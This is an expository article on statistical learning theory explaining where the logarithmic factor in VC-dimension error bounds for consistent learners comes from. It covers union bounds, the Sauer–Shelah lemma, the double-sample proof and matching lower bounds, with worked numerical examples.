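# The logarithmic factor in VC-dimension error bounds for consistent learners

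## The learning problem and the two error rates

In statistical learning theory, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a collection of classification rules is. It is mainly used to bound the error on new data of a rule that fits its training data. By the standard theorem, if an algorithm picks a rule from a collection of VC dimension d, and that rule makes no mistakes on n training examples, it mislabels a new example with probability at most about d·log(n/d)/n. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989) that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate much below d/n. The two bounds differ by a factor of log(n/d). Theorists spent decades working out whether that factor is necessary, and the answer depends on the collection of rules and on the algorithm that chooses among them.

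### Examples, hypotheses and error

The model comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work and is usually called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". An unknown probability distribution generates independent examples, each labeled positive or negative. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), illustrate this with men of medium build, defined as those who weigh between 150 and 185 pounds and are between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. If we consider only weight, an example is a man's weight, and the correct rule is the interval from 150 to 185. The learner receives n labeled weights and must return a rule of its own without knowing the interval's end points.

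The learner starts from a fixed class of hypotheses, which are candidate rules that label every possible point. Here the class contains all intervals, and each interval labels the points inside it positive and the points outside it negative. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the distribution that produced the training data. If the learner returns the interval from 152 to 185, its error is the share of men who weigh between 150 and 152 pounds. That share could be tiny or large, depending on how men's weights are distributed.

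Training data are random, so even a good learner can draw an unrepresentative sample. A guarantee therefore needs two numbers, the error level ε and the allowed probability of failure δ. The guarantee is that after n examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner returns a hypothesis of error at most ε. This must hold for every target in the class and for every distribution, since the distribution is unknown.

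The setup so far assumes the realizable case, in which some hypothesis in the class labels every example correctly. The agnostic case drops this assumption. Suppose the labels also depend on the men's height, which the learner never sees. Two men of the same weight may then have different labels, and no interval can label both correctly. Since an error below ε may be impossible for any rule, the agnostic learner instead aims for an error within ε of that of the best hypothesis in the class.

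### The worst hypothesis that fits

A consistent learner returns a hypothesis from the class that makes no mistakes on the training data. In the realizable case, this is the same as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses a hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes. The hypotheses that fit the training data perfectly form the version space. There are usually many of them, and a consistent learner may return any one.

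The choice of consistent hypothesis can affect the error a good deal. Suppose the examples are uniform on the line from 0 to 1, and the target interval is so short that none of the n training points falls inside it. Every label is then negative. A learner that returns an interval of almost no length is consistent, and its error is close to zero. A learner that returns an interval filling the widest gap between neighbouring training points is also consistent, but its error is about ln(n)/n, the length of that gap. The average gap has length about 1/n, so for 10,000 points the widest gap is about nine times the average.

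An error bound that holds for every consistent learner must hold for the worst hypothesis in the version space. It can therefore be much larger than the error of the hypothesis that a particular algorithm returns.

### Counting patterns

There are infinitely many intervals, so a proof cannot go through them one at a time. On a finite set of points, however, most intervals give the points the same labels as other intervals do. A pattern is a labelling of a finite set of points that some hypothesis in the class produces. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) introduced the growth function, which gives the largest number of patterns that a class can produce on k points.

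An interval picks out either a run of consecutive points or no points, so k points have k(k+1)/2 + 1 patterns. Two points have 4 patterns, which are all the possible labellings. Three points have 7 of the 8 possible labellings, because no interval contains the outer two points but not the middle one. Ten points have 56 of 1,024, and a hundred points have 5,051 of roughly 10^30.

The VC dimension d of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, meaning that it produces every possible labelling of those points. Intervals have VC dimension 2. The class of all finite unions of intervals shatters sets of any size, so its VC dimension is infinite. A consistent learner using that class could fit any labels by placing a tiny interval around each positive point, so its success on the training data would be no evidence that it will label the next example correctly.

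What makes d useful is the Sauer–Shelah lemma. For k ≥ d, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,d) ≤ (ek/d)^d

patterns on k points, where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of k. So the growth function equals 2^k up to k = d and after that is at most a polynomial of degree d. Nothing lies in between: no class grows like 2^√k, for instance. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had this dichotomy in 1971 with an exponent of d + 1, and Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah independently published the sharper form a year later.

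This follows by a short induction. Take k points and set the last one aside. Each pattern on the other k − 1 points extends to the last point in one way or in both, so the total is the number of patterns on k − 1 points plus the number that extend both ways. The patterns that extend both ways cannot shatter any set of d points, because adding the last point would give a shattered set of d + 1. They therefore form a class of VC dimension at most d − 1, and by induction there are few of them. With intervals, let the last point be the rightmost. The patterns that extend both ways are the empty one and the runs that reach the right-hand end, k in all. The kth point therefore adds k patterns, whereas exponential growth would require it to double the count.

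To get the closed form (ek/d)^d, we multiply the sum by (d/k)^d. Since d/k is at most 1, the result is no larger than the sum of C(k,i)·(d/k)^i over all i from 0 to k, which equals (1 + d/k)^k and so is at most e^d.

The logarithmic factor comes from this lemma. Proofs that treat patterns one by one give error bounds that grow with the logarithm of the number of patterns. The lemma bounds that number by (ek/d)^d, whose logarithm is d·log(ek/d).

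### Two rates, for two different quantities

Two error rates come out of this count, and they are easy to confuse because they share their ingredients.

The square-root rate, sqrt(d·log n/n), bounds the gap between training error and true error for all hypotheses in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. The agnostic case relies on this property because if every training error is within ε/2 of the corresponding true error, the hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes has a true error within ε of the best in the class.

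The faster rate, d·log(n/d)/n, applies only to a hypothesis with no training mistakes. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) states it for every consistent learner in the realizable case, with an added term log(1/δ)/n, where δ is the probability of failure. The square-root rate has a similar term, sqrt(log(1/δ)/n). Both terms are usually minor and can be ignored here.

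A perfect fit is strong evidence of low error because a hypothesis with error ε classifies n independent examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is tiny once n is several times 1/ε. A training error that is only close to the true error is much weaker evidence, because observed frequencies fluctuate by about 1/√n around their probabilities.

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the faster rate gives about 0.007. The square-root rate gives about 0.083 with log(n/d), as in the faster rate, and 0.096 with log n. The ratio d/n is 0.001. Published constants make all the guarantees weaker but still leave them far apart. With δ = 0.05, the inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, combined with the Sauer–Shelah lemma, bounds the gap by 0.27, while the version of the faster rate that Hanneke states bounds the error by 0.026.

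Many texts nevertheless give consistent learners the square-root rate. This is valid but weak. It holds because a hypothesis with zero training error cannot have a true error larger than the gap between the two. The habit comes from courses, which often use uniform convergence to show that ERM works. MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension* does this, though it lists the better bound for the realizable case at the end. *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021) gives ERM learners a sample size of order (d/ε²)·log(d/ε²). The ε² is right for agnostic learning, which the paper addresses, but applying the formula to a consistent learner on perfectly labelled data would call for far more examples than needed.

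The two rates are in fact the ends of one scale. Let L* be the error of the best hypothesis in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose error exceeds L* by at most a constant times

sqrt(L*·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n,

and a lower bound of the same form shows that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When L* is zero the square root vanishes and only the d/n term remains. With δ left aside, the square root takes over once L* exceeds d/n, which in the example above means one wrong label in a thousand. ERM matches this rate, up to a constant factor, at the agnostic end of the scale, but its general guarantee is weaker towards the realizable end. By the bounds that Mathiasen and colleagues quote, it carries an extra sqrt(log(1/L*)) on the first term and the familiar log(n/d) on the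 second. The first of these is harmless when L* is a fixed constant: as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, recount, a sharper technique from the 1990s removed the log factor from the agnostic sample size of ERM altogether. In the realizable case nothing similar is possible for ERM in general.

### From error to sample size and back

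Some papers state error as a function of n, others state the n that achieves a given ε, and it helps to be able to pass between the two. Write u = n/d. The faster rate then says that ε = ln(u)/u. Try u = (2/ε)·ln(1/ε). Its logarithm is ln(1/ε) + ln(2·ln(1/ε)), which is at most 2·ln(1/ε), so ln(u)/u is at most ε. Hence

n = (2d/ε)·ln(1/ε)

examples are enough, and the sample size is of order (d/ε)·log(1/ε). To go back, note that 1/ε and n/d differ only by a logarithmic factor, so their logarithms are nearly equal, and ε comes out at about (d/n)·log(n/d). The factors log(n/d) and log(1/ε) are one and the same log factor in two notations.

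Dividing by d in (ek/d)^d keeps an extra factor of d out of the logarithm. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) does the same inversion with a cruder growth bound, a constant times k^d, and gets d·log(d/ε)/ε.

For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, solving the faster rate exactly gives about 6,500 examples, compared with d/ε = 1,000. The square-root rate, with ln(n/d) as its logarithm, gives about 1.2 million. Halving ε roughly doubles the number of examples for the faster rate and roughly quadruples it for the square-root rate. Constants also matter in practice. Blumer and colleagues prove that any consistent learner succeeds with max((4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε)) examples, which is about 83,000 for the same d and ε and for δ = 0.05.

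### Who pays for the logarithm

Blumer and colleagues also give a case where the general formula requires far more examples than necessary. The class is axis-parallel rectangles in the plane, which has VC dimension 4, and the learner returns the smallest rectangle containing the positive examples. Its error can exceed ε only if the sample misses one of four strips along the sides of the target, each of probability at least ε/4. Each miss has probability at most (1 − ε/4)^n, so (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples are enough, without a log(1/ε) factor. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,750 examples, compared with about 33,000 from the formula for all consistent learners.

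*Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) cites a construction showing that, for every d, there are a class and a distribution on which ERM in general needs on the order of (d/ε)·log(1/ε) examples. The bound therefore cannot be improved for all classes and all consistent learners together, but a particular learner on a particular class may not need the log factor. Which classes, and which ways of choosing a hypothesis, make the log factor necessary?

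## Finite and countable lists of hypotheses

For a finite class, the error bound for consistent learners contains the logarithm of the number of hypotheses instead of log(n/d), and it does not involve the growth function. The proof takes a few lines and uses only the union bound, which also appears in most of the harder proofs.

### One hypothesis, then a list

If a hypothesis is fixed before any data arrive and has error above ε, it fits all n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). For ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, (1 − ε)^n is about 0.00004.

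A learner, however, picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, choosing one that fits. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. Any given poor archer is unlikely to hit the bullseye, but in a large enough crowd of poor archers someone probably will. The proof therefore has to cover every bad hypothesis the learner might have picked.

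The union bound does this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Understanding Machine Learning*, the 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, applies it to the events "this bad hypothesis survives the training data". A finite class H has at most |H| bad hypotheses, so some bad one survives with probability at most |H|·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

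ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits the training data has error at most this, so the bound holds for whichever one a consistent learner returns.

For δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the error bound is 0.003 for one hypothesis, 0.0099 for a thousand, and 0.0168 for a million. Making the list a thousand times longer adds only 6.9 to the numerator. The textbook also notes that storing real numbers in 64 bits makes an infinite class such as axis-parallel rectangles finite. A rectangle needs four numbers, so there are at most 2^256 of them, and ln|H| is 177. Reaching ε = 0.01 then requires about 18,000 examples by this formula. The general formula for consistent learners gave 33,000, and the argument tailored to the smallest enclosing rectangle gave 1,750.

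A class needs at least 2^d hypotheses to shatter d points, so ln|H| is at least 0.69·d. The class of all labellings of a domain with only d points has exactly 2^d members, so the finite bound gives it an error of about 0.69·d/n, with no log factor. The bound gives no guarantee when the class is too large for the sample. Seldin's example is using a student's ID to predict whether their birthday falls on an even or odd day, with all 2^(2n) possible rules for 2n students and a sample of n. Here ln|H|/n is 1.39, so the bound is above 1. A consistent learner does in fact do badly, because it sees at most half of the students and can only guess for the rest, which makes its expected error at least 1/4.

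### What the union bound wastes

The probability that at least one of two events A and B happens is exactly P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The union bound drops the last term, adding the failure probabilities as if two failures never occurred together.

Overlap between events need not make the sum of their probabilities much larger than the true probability that at least one happens. For a thousand independent events with probability 0.00005 each, the sum is 0.05 and the true probability is 0.0488. The gap becomes large when the events tend to happen on the same samples. If the sum is K times the true probability, the error bound is too large by ln(K)/n.

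A grid of thresholds shows how loose the finite-class bound can be. Suppose the examples are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the hypotheses are evenly spaced cuts, each labeling everything to its right positive. One of the cuts is the target. The error of any other cut is its distance from the target, and that cut is consistent with the training data only if no training point falls between the two. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0099 with a thousand cuts, 0.0168 with a million, and 0.031 with a trillion. The bound grows without limit as the grid gets finer, yet a learner choosing among a trillion cuts faces practically the same problem as one choosing among a million.

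Suppose two neighbouring cuts on the grid of a million both lie about 0.01 to the right of the target. If the nearer one survives the 1,000 examples, the farther one also survives with probability 0.999, because only an example that falls between them could eliminate the farther one alone. The union bound still adds both probabilities in full. A bad cut to the right of the target can survive only if the nearest bad cut on that side does, and the same holds on the left. The union bound therefore needs to cover only two events, whatever N is. Replacing ln N with ln 2 gives a bound of 0.0037 for every grid.

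Seldin notes that similar hypotheses tend to have low training error by chance on the same samples, so the number of hypotheses is the wrong measure of how much choice the learner has. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) likewise calls the union bound crude when many hypotheses have very similar losses, and adds that the proof fails for a continuous class.

### An infinite list

The proof never needed the hypotheses to share δ equally. It needed the shares to add up to at most δ. Given an infinite sequence h₁, h₂, …, let hypothesis k have the share δ/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), the shares telescope and add up to exactly δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h_k that fits the data has error at most

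(ln(k(k+1)) + ln(1/δ))/n ≤ (2·ln(k+1) + ln(1/δ))/n.

If the kth hypothesis gets a share 1/(k(k+1)) of the failure probability, the term in the numerator for the thousandth hypothesis is 13.8, about twice the 6.9 it would be in a finite list of a thousand. It is hard to make this term much smaller. Seldin explains that shares of 1/k are impossible because their sum diverges, so the shares must shrink faster than that, and 1/(k(k+1)) shrinks nearly as slowly as a simple formula allows. Shares that shrink much faster make the term far larger. With shares of 2^(−k), it would be 693 for the thousandth hypothesis.

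The bound now differs between hypotheses, so the choice among consistent ones matters. The sensible rule is to return the earliest consistent hypothesis in the list. If the target is h_K, the learner never goes past position K, so its error is at most (2·ln(K+1) + ln(1/δ))/n.

This gives a guarantee even for some classes of infinite VC dimension. For example, the finite unions of intervals with rational end points form a countable class, so they can be listed. The learner that wraps a tiny interval around each positive example still learns nothing, because it returns hypotheses so far down the list that their bounds are useless. The learner that returns the first hypothesis in the list that fits the data succeeds on any target, given enough examples. But nobody knows K beforehand, so no single sample size is enough for all targets. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls this weaker property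 nonuniform learnability.

We can also assign shares without a list, by writing each hypothesis as a string of bits in a code where no string is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−length) then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as shares, and the term for a hypothesis of length b is b·ln 2. A rule that takes a 1,000-bit program to write down needs about 70,000 examples for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. This bound is often called Occam's razor. It holds for any such code, provided the learner commits to the code before seeing the data. This condition answers the textbook's objection that we can make any chosen hypothesis short by changing the code. The 2025 paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* applies bounds of this kind to neural networks, using the storage size of the trained model as an upper limit on its complexity.

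### Classes of growing VC dimension

The members of the list can themselves be infinite classes. Let H₁, H₂, … be nested, with H_k of VC dimension k, and give H_k the share δ/(k(k+1)). The general bound for consistent learners already contains a term ln(1/δ)/n for each class. Replacing δ by the share adds ln(k(k+1))/n to it and changes nothing else. So a learner that returns a consistent hypothesis from the smallest class that has one gets, up to constants,

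(k·ln(n/k) + 2·ln(k+1) + ln(1/δ))/n,

where k is the index of that class.

For n = 10,000 and k = 10, the class's own term is 0.0069 and the selection adds 0.0005. For the same n and k = 100, the term is 0.046 and the selection adds 0.0009. So not knowing the right dimension adds little to the bound, and proportionally less as the dimension grows.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced this idea in 1974 as structural risk minimisation. It is mainly used with imperfect labels, where larger classes always fit the training data at least as well and a learner needs some reason to stop enlarging them. The learner minimises training error plus a penalty for the class. *Understanding Machine Learning* illustrates this with polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 10 fitted to the same points. The tenth-degree curve has the lowest training error but overfits, while the penalised rule selects degree 3.

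In *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi show that, in this setting, selection adds sqrt(2·ln k/n) for n examples when the penalty comes from the VC dimension. With k and the dimension both 10 and n = 10,000, that is 0.021, compared with 0.100 for the uncertainty within the class. Selection is a larger share of the total than in the realizable case, but still less than half. If the error estimates for the individual classes are accurate at the fast rate, the added term shrinks to 2·ln k/m, where m measures the precision of those estimates.

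The method works for exactly those classes that are a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. The class of all functions on an infinite domain is not such a union, so no ordering makes it learnable, even with a sample size that depends on the target.

### Every sample size at once

These guarantees each hold for a single n chosen beforehand. Someone who watches the data arrive and stops when the bound looks good enough needs a guarantee for every n simultaneously. Another weighted union bound provides this by giving sample size n the share δ/(n(n+1)) of the failure probability, which adds about 2·ln n to the numerator. For a list of a thousand hypotheses with δ = 0.05, the bound at n = 10,000 rises from 0.0010 to 0.0028.

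Splitting δ only over the sample sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives a smaller logarithmic term than splitting it over all n. A hypothesis that fits the first 10,000 examples also fits the first 8,192, so the guarantee from the last doubling remains valid until the next one. The number 8,192 is the fourteenth in the sequence, and its share of δ contributes a term of ln(14·15) = 5.3, compared with 18.4 for a split over all n. In general the term is about 2·ln ln n plus a small constant. However, the guarantee at n may use only about half the available examples. At n = 10,000 the bound is 0.0019, compared with 0.0028 for the split over all n, but just before 16,384 it is still 0.0019, while the split over all n gives 0.0018.

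For a finite list and perfect labels, neither split is necessary. Consider a hypothesis with error p, and let n₀ be the first sample size at which the ordinary bound (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n drops below p. The hypothesis can violate the bound only at n₀ or later, and only if it classified the first n₀ examples correctly. That has probability at most e^(−p·n₀), which is below δ/|H|. Summing over the list gives a total failure probability of at most δ, so the ordinary bound holds at every n simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. As with the neighbouring thresholds, the failures at different sample sizes overlap heavily, so adding up their probabilities would loosen the bound unnecessarily.

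Imperfect labels change this, because a hypothesis's training error then moves up and down as examples arrive, and one that looks bad now can look good later. The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem on sums of random variables, implies that no interval around a running average can be valid at all times and shrink faster than sqrt(ln ln n/n). Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, reach that rate with explicit constants. They start with a straight line that the sum's deviation from its mean has probability at most a chosen α of ever crossing. Dividing this line by n gives an interval for the average whose width never falls to zero, so they divide time into stretches of geometrically growing length, fit a line to each, and split the failure probability over the stretches.

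For a single fixed hypothesis, n = 10,000 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error within 0.014 of the training error at that one sample size. The formula based on geometrically spaced sample sizes, which has a ln ln n rate, widens this to 0.021 to cover all sample sizes together, whereas Hoeffding's inequality with δ split over every n gives 0.033. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) uses the same spacing to get the ln ln n rate for PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to randomised choices of hypothesis. According to *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025), iterated-logarithm bounds tend to be looser than bounds with a plain ln n at the sample sizes found in practice, despite their better rate.

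These logarithms differ from the log factor in the general theorem, d·ln(n/d), where the logarithm multiplies the dimension. The terms for the position in a list, the index of a class or the sample size are added once, next to ln(1/δ), whatever d is. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, d·ln(n/d) is 69, while even the wasteful 2·ln n is 18.4, which adds only about as much as three extra dimensions. The term 2·ln ln n grows from 4.4 to 5.8 as n goes from ten thousand to a hundred million. Removing the log factor from the general bound is therefore a separate problem from making any of these terms smaller.

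### Hypotheses that depend on the data

Applying a weighted union bound to only the hypotheses that a learner produces as data arrive is a mistake. If the learner produces ten, this would add ln 10 to the numerator. But (1 − ε)^n is the probability that a hypothesis with error ε is consistent with all n examples when it is chosen without reference to them, and the learner chose these ten by looking at the examples.

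*Understanding Machine Learning* describes a predictor that repeats the recorded label on every training point and predicts "negative" everywhere else. If half of all fresh examples are positive and no point repeats, it makes no training mistakes but has an error of 1/2. For n = 1,000, treating it as a list of one hypothesis would wrongly bound its error by 0.003 with 95% confidence.

One valid repair is to count every hypothesis the learner could have produced on any data. How much this increases the bound depends on how the data influence the choice. For example, a learner might propose a hypothesis, receive only its number of training mistakes, and use that number to choose the next proposal. Each answer is one of n + 1 numbers, so the tenth proposal can be any of (n+1)^9 hypotheses. For n = 10,000, this puts 83 in the numerator instead of the 2.3 from the naive count. If the learner is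 told only whether each proposal fits perfectly, and stops at the first that does, it can follow only one sequence of proposals. It could have written out that sequence beforehand, so the naive count is correct. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues, 2002) extends the Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory to learners whose whole class depends on the data, with a complexity measure and a version of structural risk minimisation suited to that case.

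The other repair is to test the candidates on fresh examples. However the learner arrived at its T candidates, they are a fixed list with respect to data drawn after training. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that makes no mistakes on m fresh examples has error at most (ln T + ln(1/δ))/m, which is 0.0076 for a hundred candidates, a thousand fresh examples and δ = 0.05. Seldin describes ordinary validation this way, as learning a second time from a short finite class. The m examples can't be used for training, and they are fresh only for the first test. If the learner revises its candidates after seeing the results and tests them on the same examples, it is again choosing candidates using the data that evaluate them.

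A learner can also get fresh examples from the stream itself by replacing its current hypothesis only when that hypothesis makes a mistake. The examples that arrive after each replacement are fresh for the new hypothesis. If the learner allows the kth hypothesis a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)), it can accept that hypothesis after (ln(k(k+1)) + ln(1/δ))/ε correct predictions in a row. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis needs a run of about 370 and the hundredth about 1,220.

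With an infinite class and no fresh examples, a union bound has to cover every hypothesis the learner could have returned, and there are infinitely many. The class produces at most (en/d)^d label patterns on the n training points, but we can't simply apply the union bound to one hypothesis per pattern. The patterns depend on which points are drawn, so the hypotheses chosen to represent them do too, and the bound (1 − ε)^n applies only to a hypothesis fixed before the sample is drawn.

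## Any class of finite VC dimension, with a consistent learner

The weighted shares used for countable lists fail for a class such as all intervals, because uncountably many positive shares can't have a finite sum. The training points alone can't distinguish the target from a bad hypothesis that happens to fit, since both label those points correctly. A proof has to compare hypotheses on further points, where the bad ones make mistakes. It must use only finitely many points, so that there are finitely many label patterns to count.

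The double-sample argument gives a bound that Hanneke traces to 1974 work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Hanneke traces its constants to Blumer and colleagues, whose proof runs as follows.

### A second, imaginary sample

We call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. We want to bound the probability of event A, that some bad hypothesis fits all n training points. Suppose we draw n more points from the same distribution, which we use only in the proof.

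A bad hypothesis that fits the training points is expected to make more than εn mistakes on the imaginary points. If n is at least 2/ε, it makes at least εn/2 mistakes there with probability above 1/2. For n ≥ 8/ε this follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance of a random quantity to limit how often it falls far from its mean. Values of n between 2/ε and 8/ε need a direct calculation. The true probability is usually much higher than 1/2. For ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, it is about 0.97. These bounds hold even though the hypothesis depends on the training points, because it does not depend on the imaginary ones.

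Now let event B be that some hypothesis in the class fits the training points and makes at least εn/2 mistakes on the imaginary ones. Whenever A happens, B happens too with probability above 1/2, so

P(A) ≤ 2·P(B).

Unlike A, event B depends only on how the hypotheses label 2n points.

### Shuffling the two halves

All 2n points are independent draws from one distribution, so we can draw them as a single batch and then split it at random into a training half and an imaginary half of n points each, without changing any probability. We then fix the batch, so that only the split is random.

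A pattern that disagrees with the target's labels at k points of the batch can cause event B only if k is at least εn/2 and all k points land in the imaginary half. The first of these points lands there with probability 1/2. Given that it does, the second lands there with probability (n−1)/(2n−1), which is less than 1/2 because one place is taken, and so on. All k therefore land there with probability at most 2^(−k). For n = 10 and k = 3, the exact probability is 0.105, compared with the bound of 0.125. Since k must be at least εn/2, a single pattern causes event B with probability at most 2^(−εn/2).

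### Adding up the patterns

We fixed the batch before dealing it out, so its patterns are also fixed in advance and the union bound applies to them. This was impossible with patterns on the training points, which changed with the sample. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (2en/d)^d patterns on 2n points. Hence, for every batch and therefore also on average over batches,

P(A) ≤ 2·(2en/d)^d·2^(−εn/2).

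The condition n ≥ 2/ε does no harm, since for smaller n the right-hand side is above 1 anyway. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

ε = (2/n)·(d·log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the version space has at most this error. The argument does not require the target to belong to the class. That assumption only guarantees that the learner can always find a consistent hypothesis.

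For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term in the brackets is 124.1 and the second is 5.3, so the bound is 0.026. A hypothesis with exactly this error would make about 259 mistakes on average on the imaginary sample, and the proof relies on half of them, about 129. A random deal puts all 129 mistakes in the imaginary half with probability about 2^(−129). There are at most 2^124 patterns, so their probabilities add up to at most about 2^(−5.3), or 0.025. The factor of 2 from the imaginary sample brings this to δ = 0.05.

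### Where the logarithm enters

The log factor comes from summing over the patterns, because d·log₂(2en/d) is the logarithm of their number. The other steps contribute only constants. The factor of 2 in P(A) ≤ 2·P(B) adds 1 to the sum in the brackets, and relying on only half the expected mistakes doubles the bound.

Each doubling of n adds d to the logarithm of the number of patterns. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, going from 10,000 to 20,000 examples therefore lowers the bound from 0.0259 to 0.0139, a reduction of slightly less than half. With the same d and δ, the bound is 19 times d/n at 1,000 examples, 26 times at 10,000 and 39 times at a million.

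More careful arithmetic changes the constants but does not remove the logarithm. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, quote a 1976 version by Devroye and Wagner with e^(−εn/4) in place of 2^(−εn/2) and 4 in place of 2. This version gives 0.036 in the same example. Replacing (2en/d)^d with the exact sum from the Sauer–Shelah lemma lowers the bound of 0.0259 only to 0.0253.

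### A class for which the proof fails

The argument assumes that event B has a probability. Blumer and colleagues describe a class of VC dimension 1 for which it has none. Their example relies on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. If it holds, we can reorder the numbers from 0 to 1 so that only countably many come before any given number. Each hypothesis in the class labels as positive all numbers from some place in this order onwards. The target labels every number negative, and the examples are drawn uniformly from the numbers from 0 to 1.

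After any n examples, a learner can return the hypothesis whose positive region begins just after the last training point in this order. This hypothesis makes no training mistakes, but its positive region contains all but countably many numbers, so its error is 1 for every n.

The proof fails at the shuffling step. With n = 1, event B is that the imaginary point comes later in the order than the training point. This has probability 1 for any fixed training point but 0 for any fixed imaginary point, and shuffling the two points would give 1/2, so B cannot have a consistent probability. Intervals, rectangles and half-spaces avoid this problem because each class has a countable part, such as the rectangles with rational corners, that approximates every other member point by point, which is enough for the proof.

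### Two places where the proof could be loose

The union bound ignores overlap between patterns, as it did between neighbouring cuts on the grid of thresholds. Suppose two patterns each make 130 mistakes on a batch of 20,000 points, and 129 of those mistakes are shared. If all the mistakes of one pattern land in the imaginary half, then all the mistakes of the other do too with probability 0.497, because only one of them is not shared. The proof still adds 2^(−130) for each pattern.

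The other possible source of slack is that the proof counts every pattern, whatever its number of mistakes. A pattern with 1,000 mistakes has them all in the imaginary half with probability at most 2^(−1000), but the proof uses the same bound, 2^(−129), as for a pattern with 129 mistakes. Only patterns with not many more than εn/2 mistakes contribute much to the true probability, and there may be far fewer of these than (2en/d)^d.

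A class is intersection-closed if the overlap of any two positive regions is also the positive region of a hypothesis in the class, as with axis-parallel rectangles. In *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, Auer and Ortner study the learner that returns the smallest such region containing all positive examples. This region always lies inside the target's, so the learner errs only on positive points outside it.

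Any rectangle in the plane that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points in the batch contains all the positive points. So if the learner's rectangle leaves out any positive point, it leaves out at least one of these four. We can remove the four and repeat the argument on the rest. Each round removes at least one of the points the rectangle leaves out, so if there are k of them, they all lie among the first 4k points removed. In an intersection-closed class of VC dimension d, they lie among at most dk points, on which the class has at most (ek)^d patterns. There are thus at most (ek)^d ways to make k mistakes, a bound that does not depend on n.

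The failure probability is now at most twice the sum of (ek)^d·2^(−k) over all k ≥ εn/2. For boxes in five dimensions, which have VC dimension 10, and δ = 0.05, this gives an error bound of about 170/n. That is 0.017 at n = 10,000, compared with 0.026 from the general bound, and 0.00017 at n = 1,000,000, compared with 0.00039. The sample size is of order (d·log d + log(1/δ))/ε, with log d in place of log(1/ε). Hanneke later removed the log d. These results hold for the learner that returns the smallest region, but do not extend to every consistent learner on the same classes.

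### A floor for every learner

No learner guarantees error below a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n for every distribution and every target, so no analysis can give a smaller bound. The d term comes from points whose labels the learner cannot infer from other points.

Take d points that the class shatters. Give d − 1 of them probability 1/n each and put the remaining probability on the last one. After n examples, any given rare point has failed to appear with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 1/e, or 37%. The class contains every labelling of the d points, so the labels that the learner has seen carry no information about the others. If we choose the target's labels by tossing coins, the learner is wrong on each unseen point with probability 1/2, whatever its method. Its expected error is then at least about

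(d − 1)·(1/n)·(1/e)·(1/2) = (d − 1)/(2en),

and at least one target must be as bad for the learner as this average. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the floor is 0.00017.

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues turned this idea into a bound in terms of ε and δ by giving the rare points a total probability of 8ε. If the learner has (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, an average of (d − 1)/4 land on rare points, so there is a good chance that at least half of the rare points remain unseen. In that case, with labels chosen at random, the learner mislabels at least a quarter of the rare points on average, so its average error is at least 2ε. A learner that gets the common point right has error at most 8ε, so for its error to average 2ε, it must exceed ε at least one time in seven. Therefore, a learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples whenever ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. This bound applies even to learners that have unlimited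 computing power, use randomisation or return a function outside the class.

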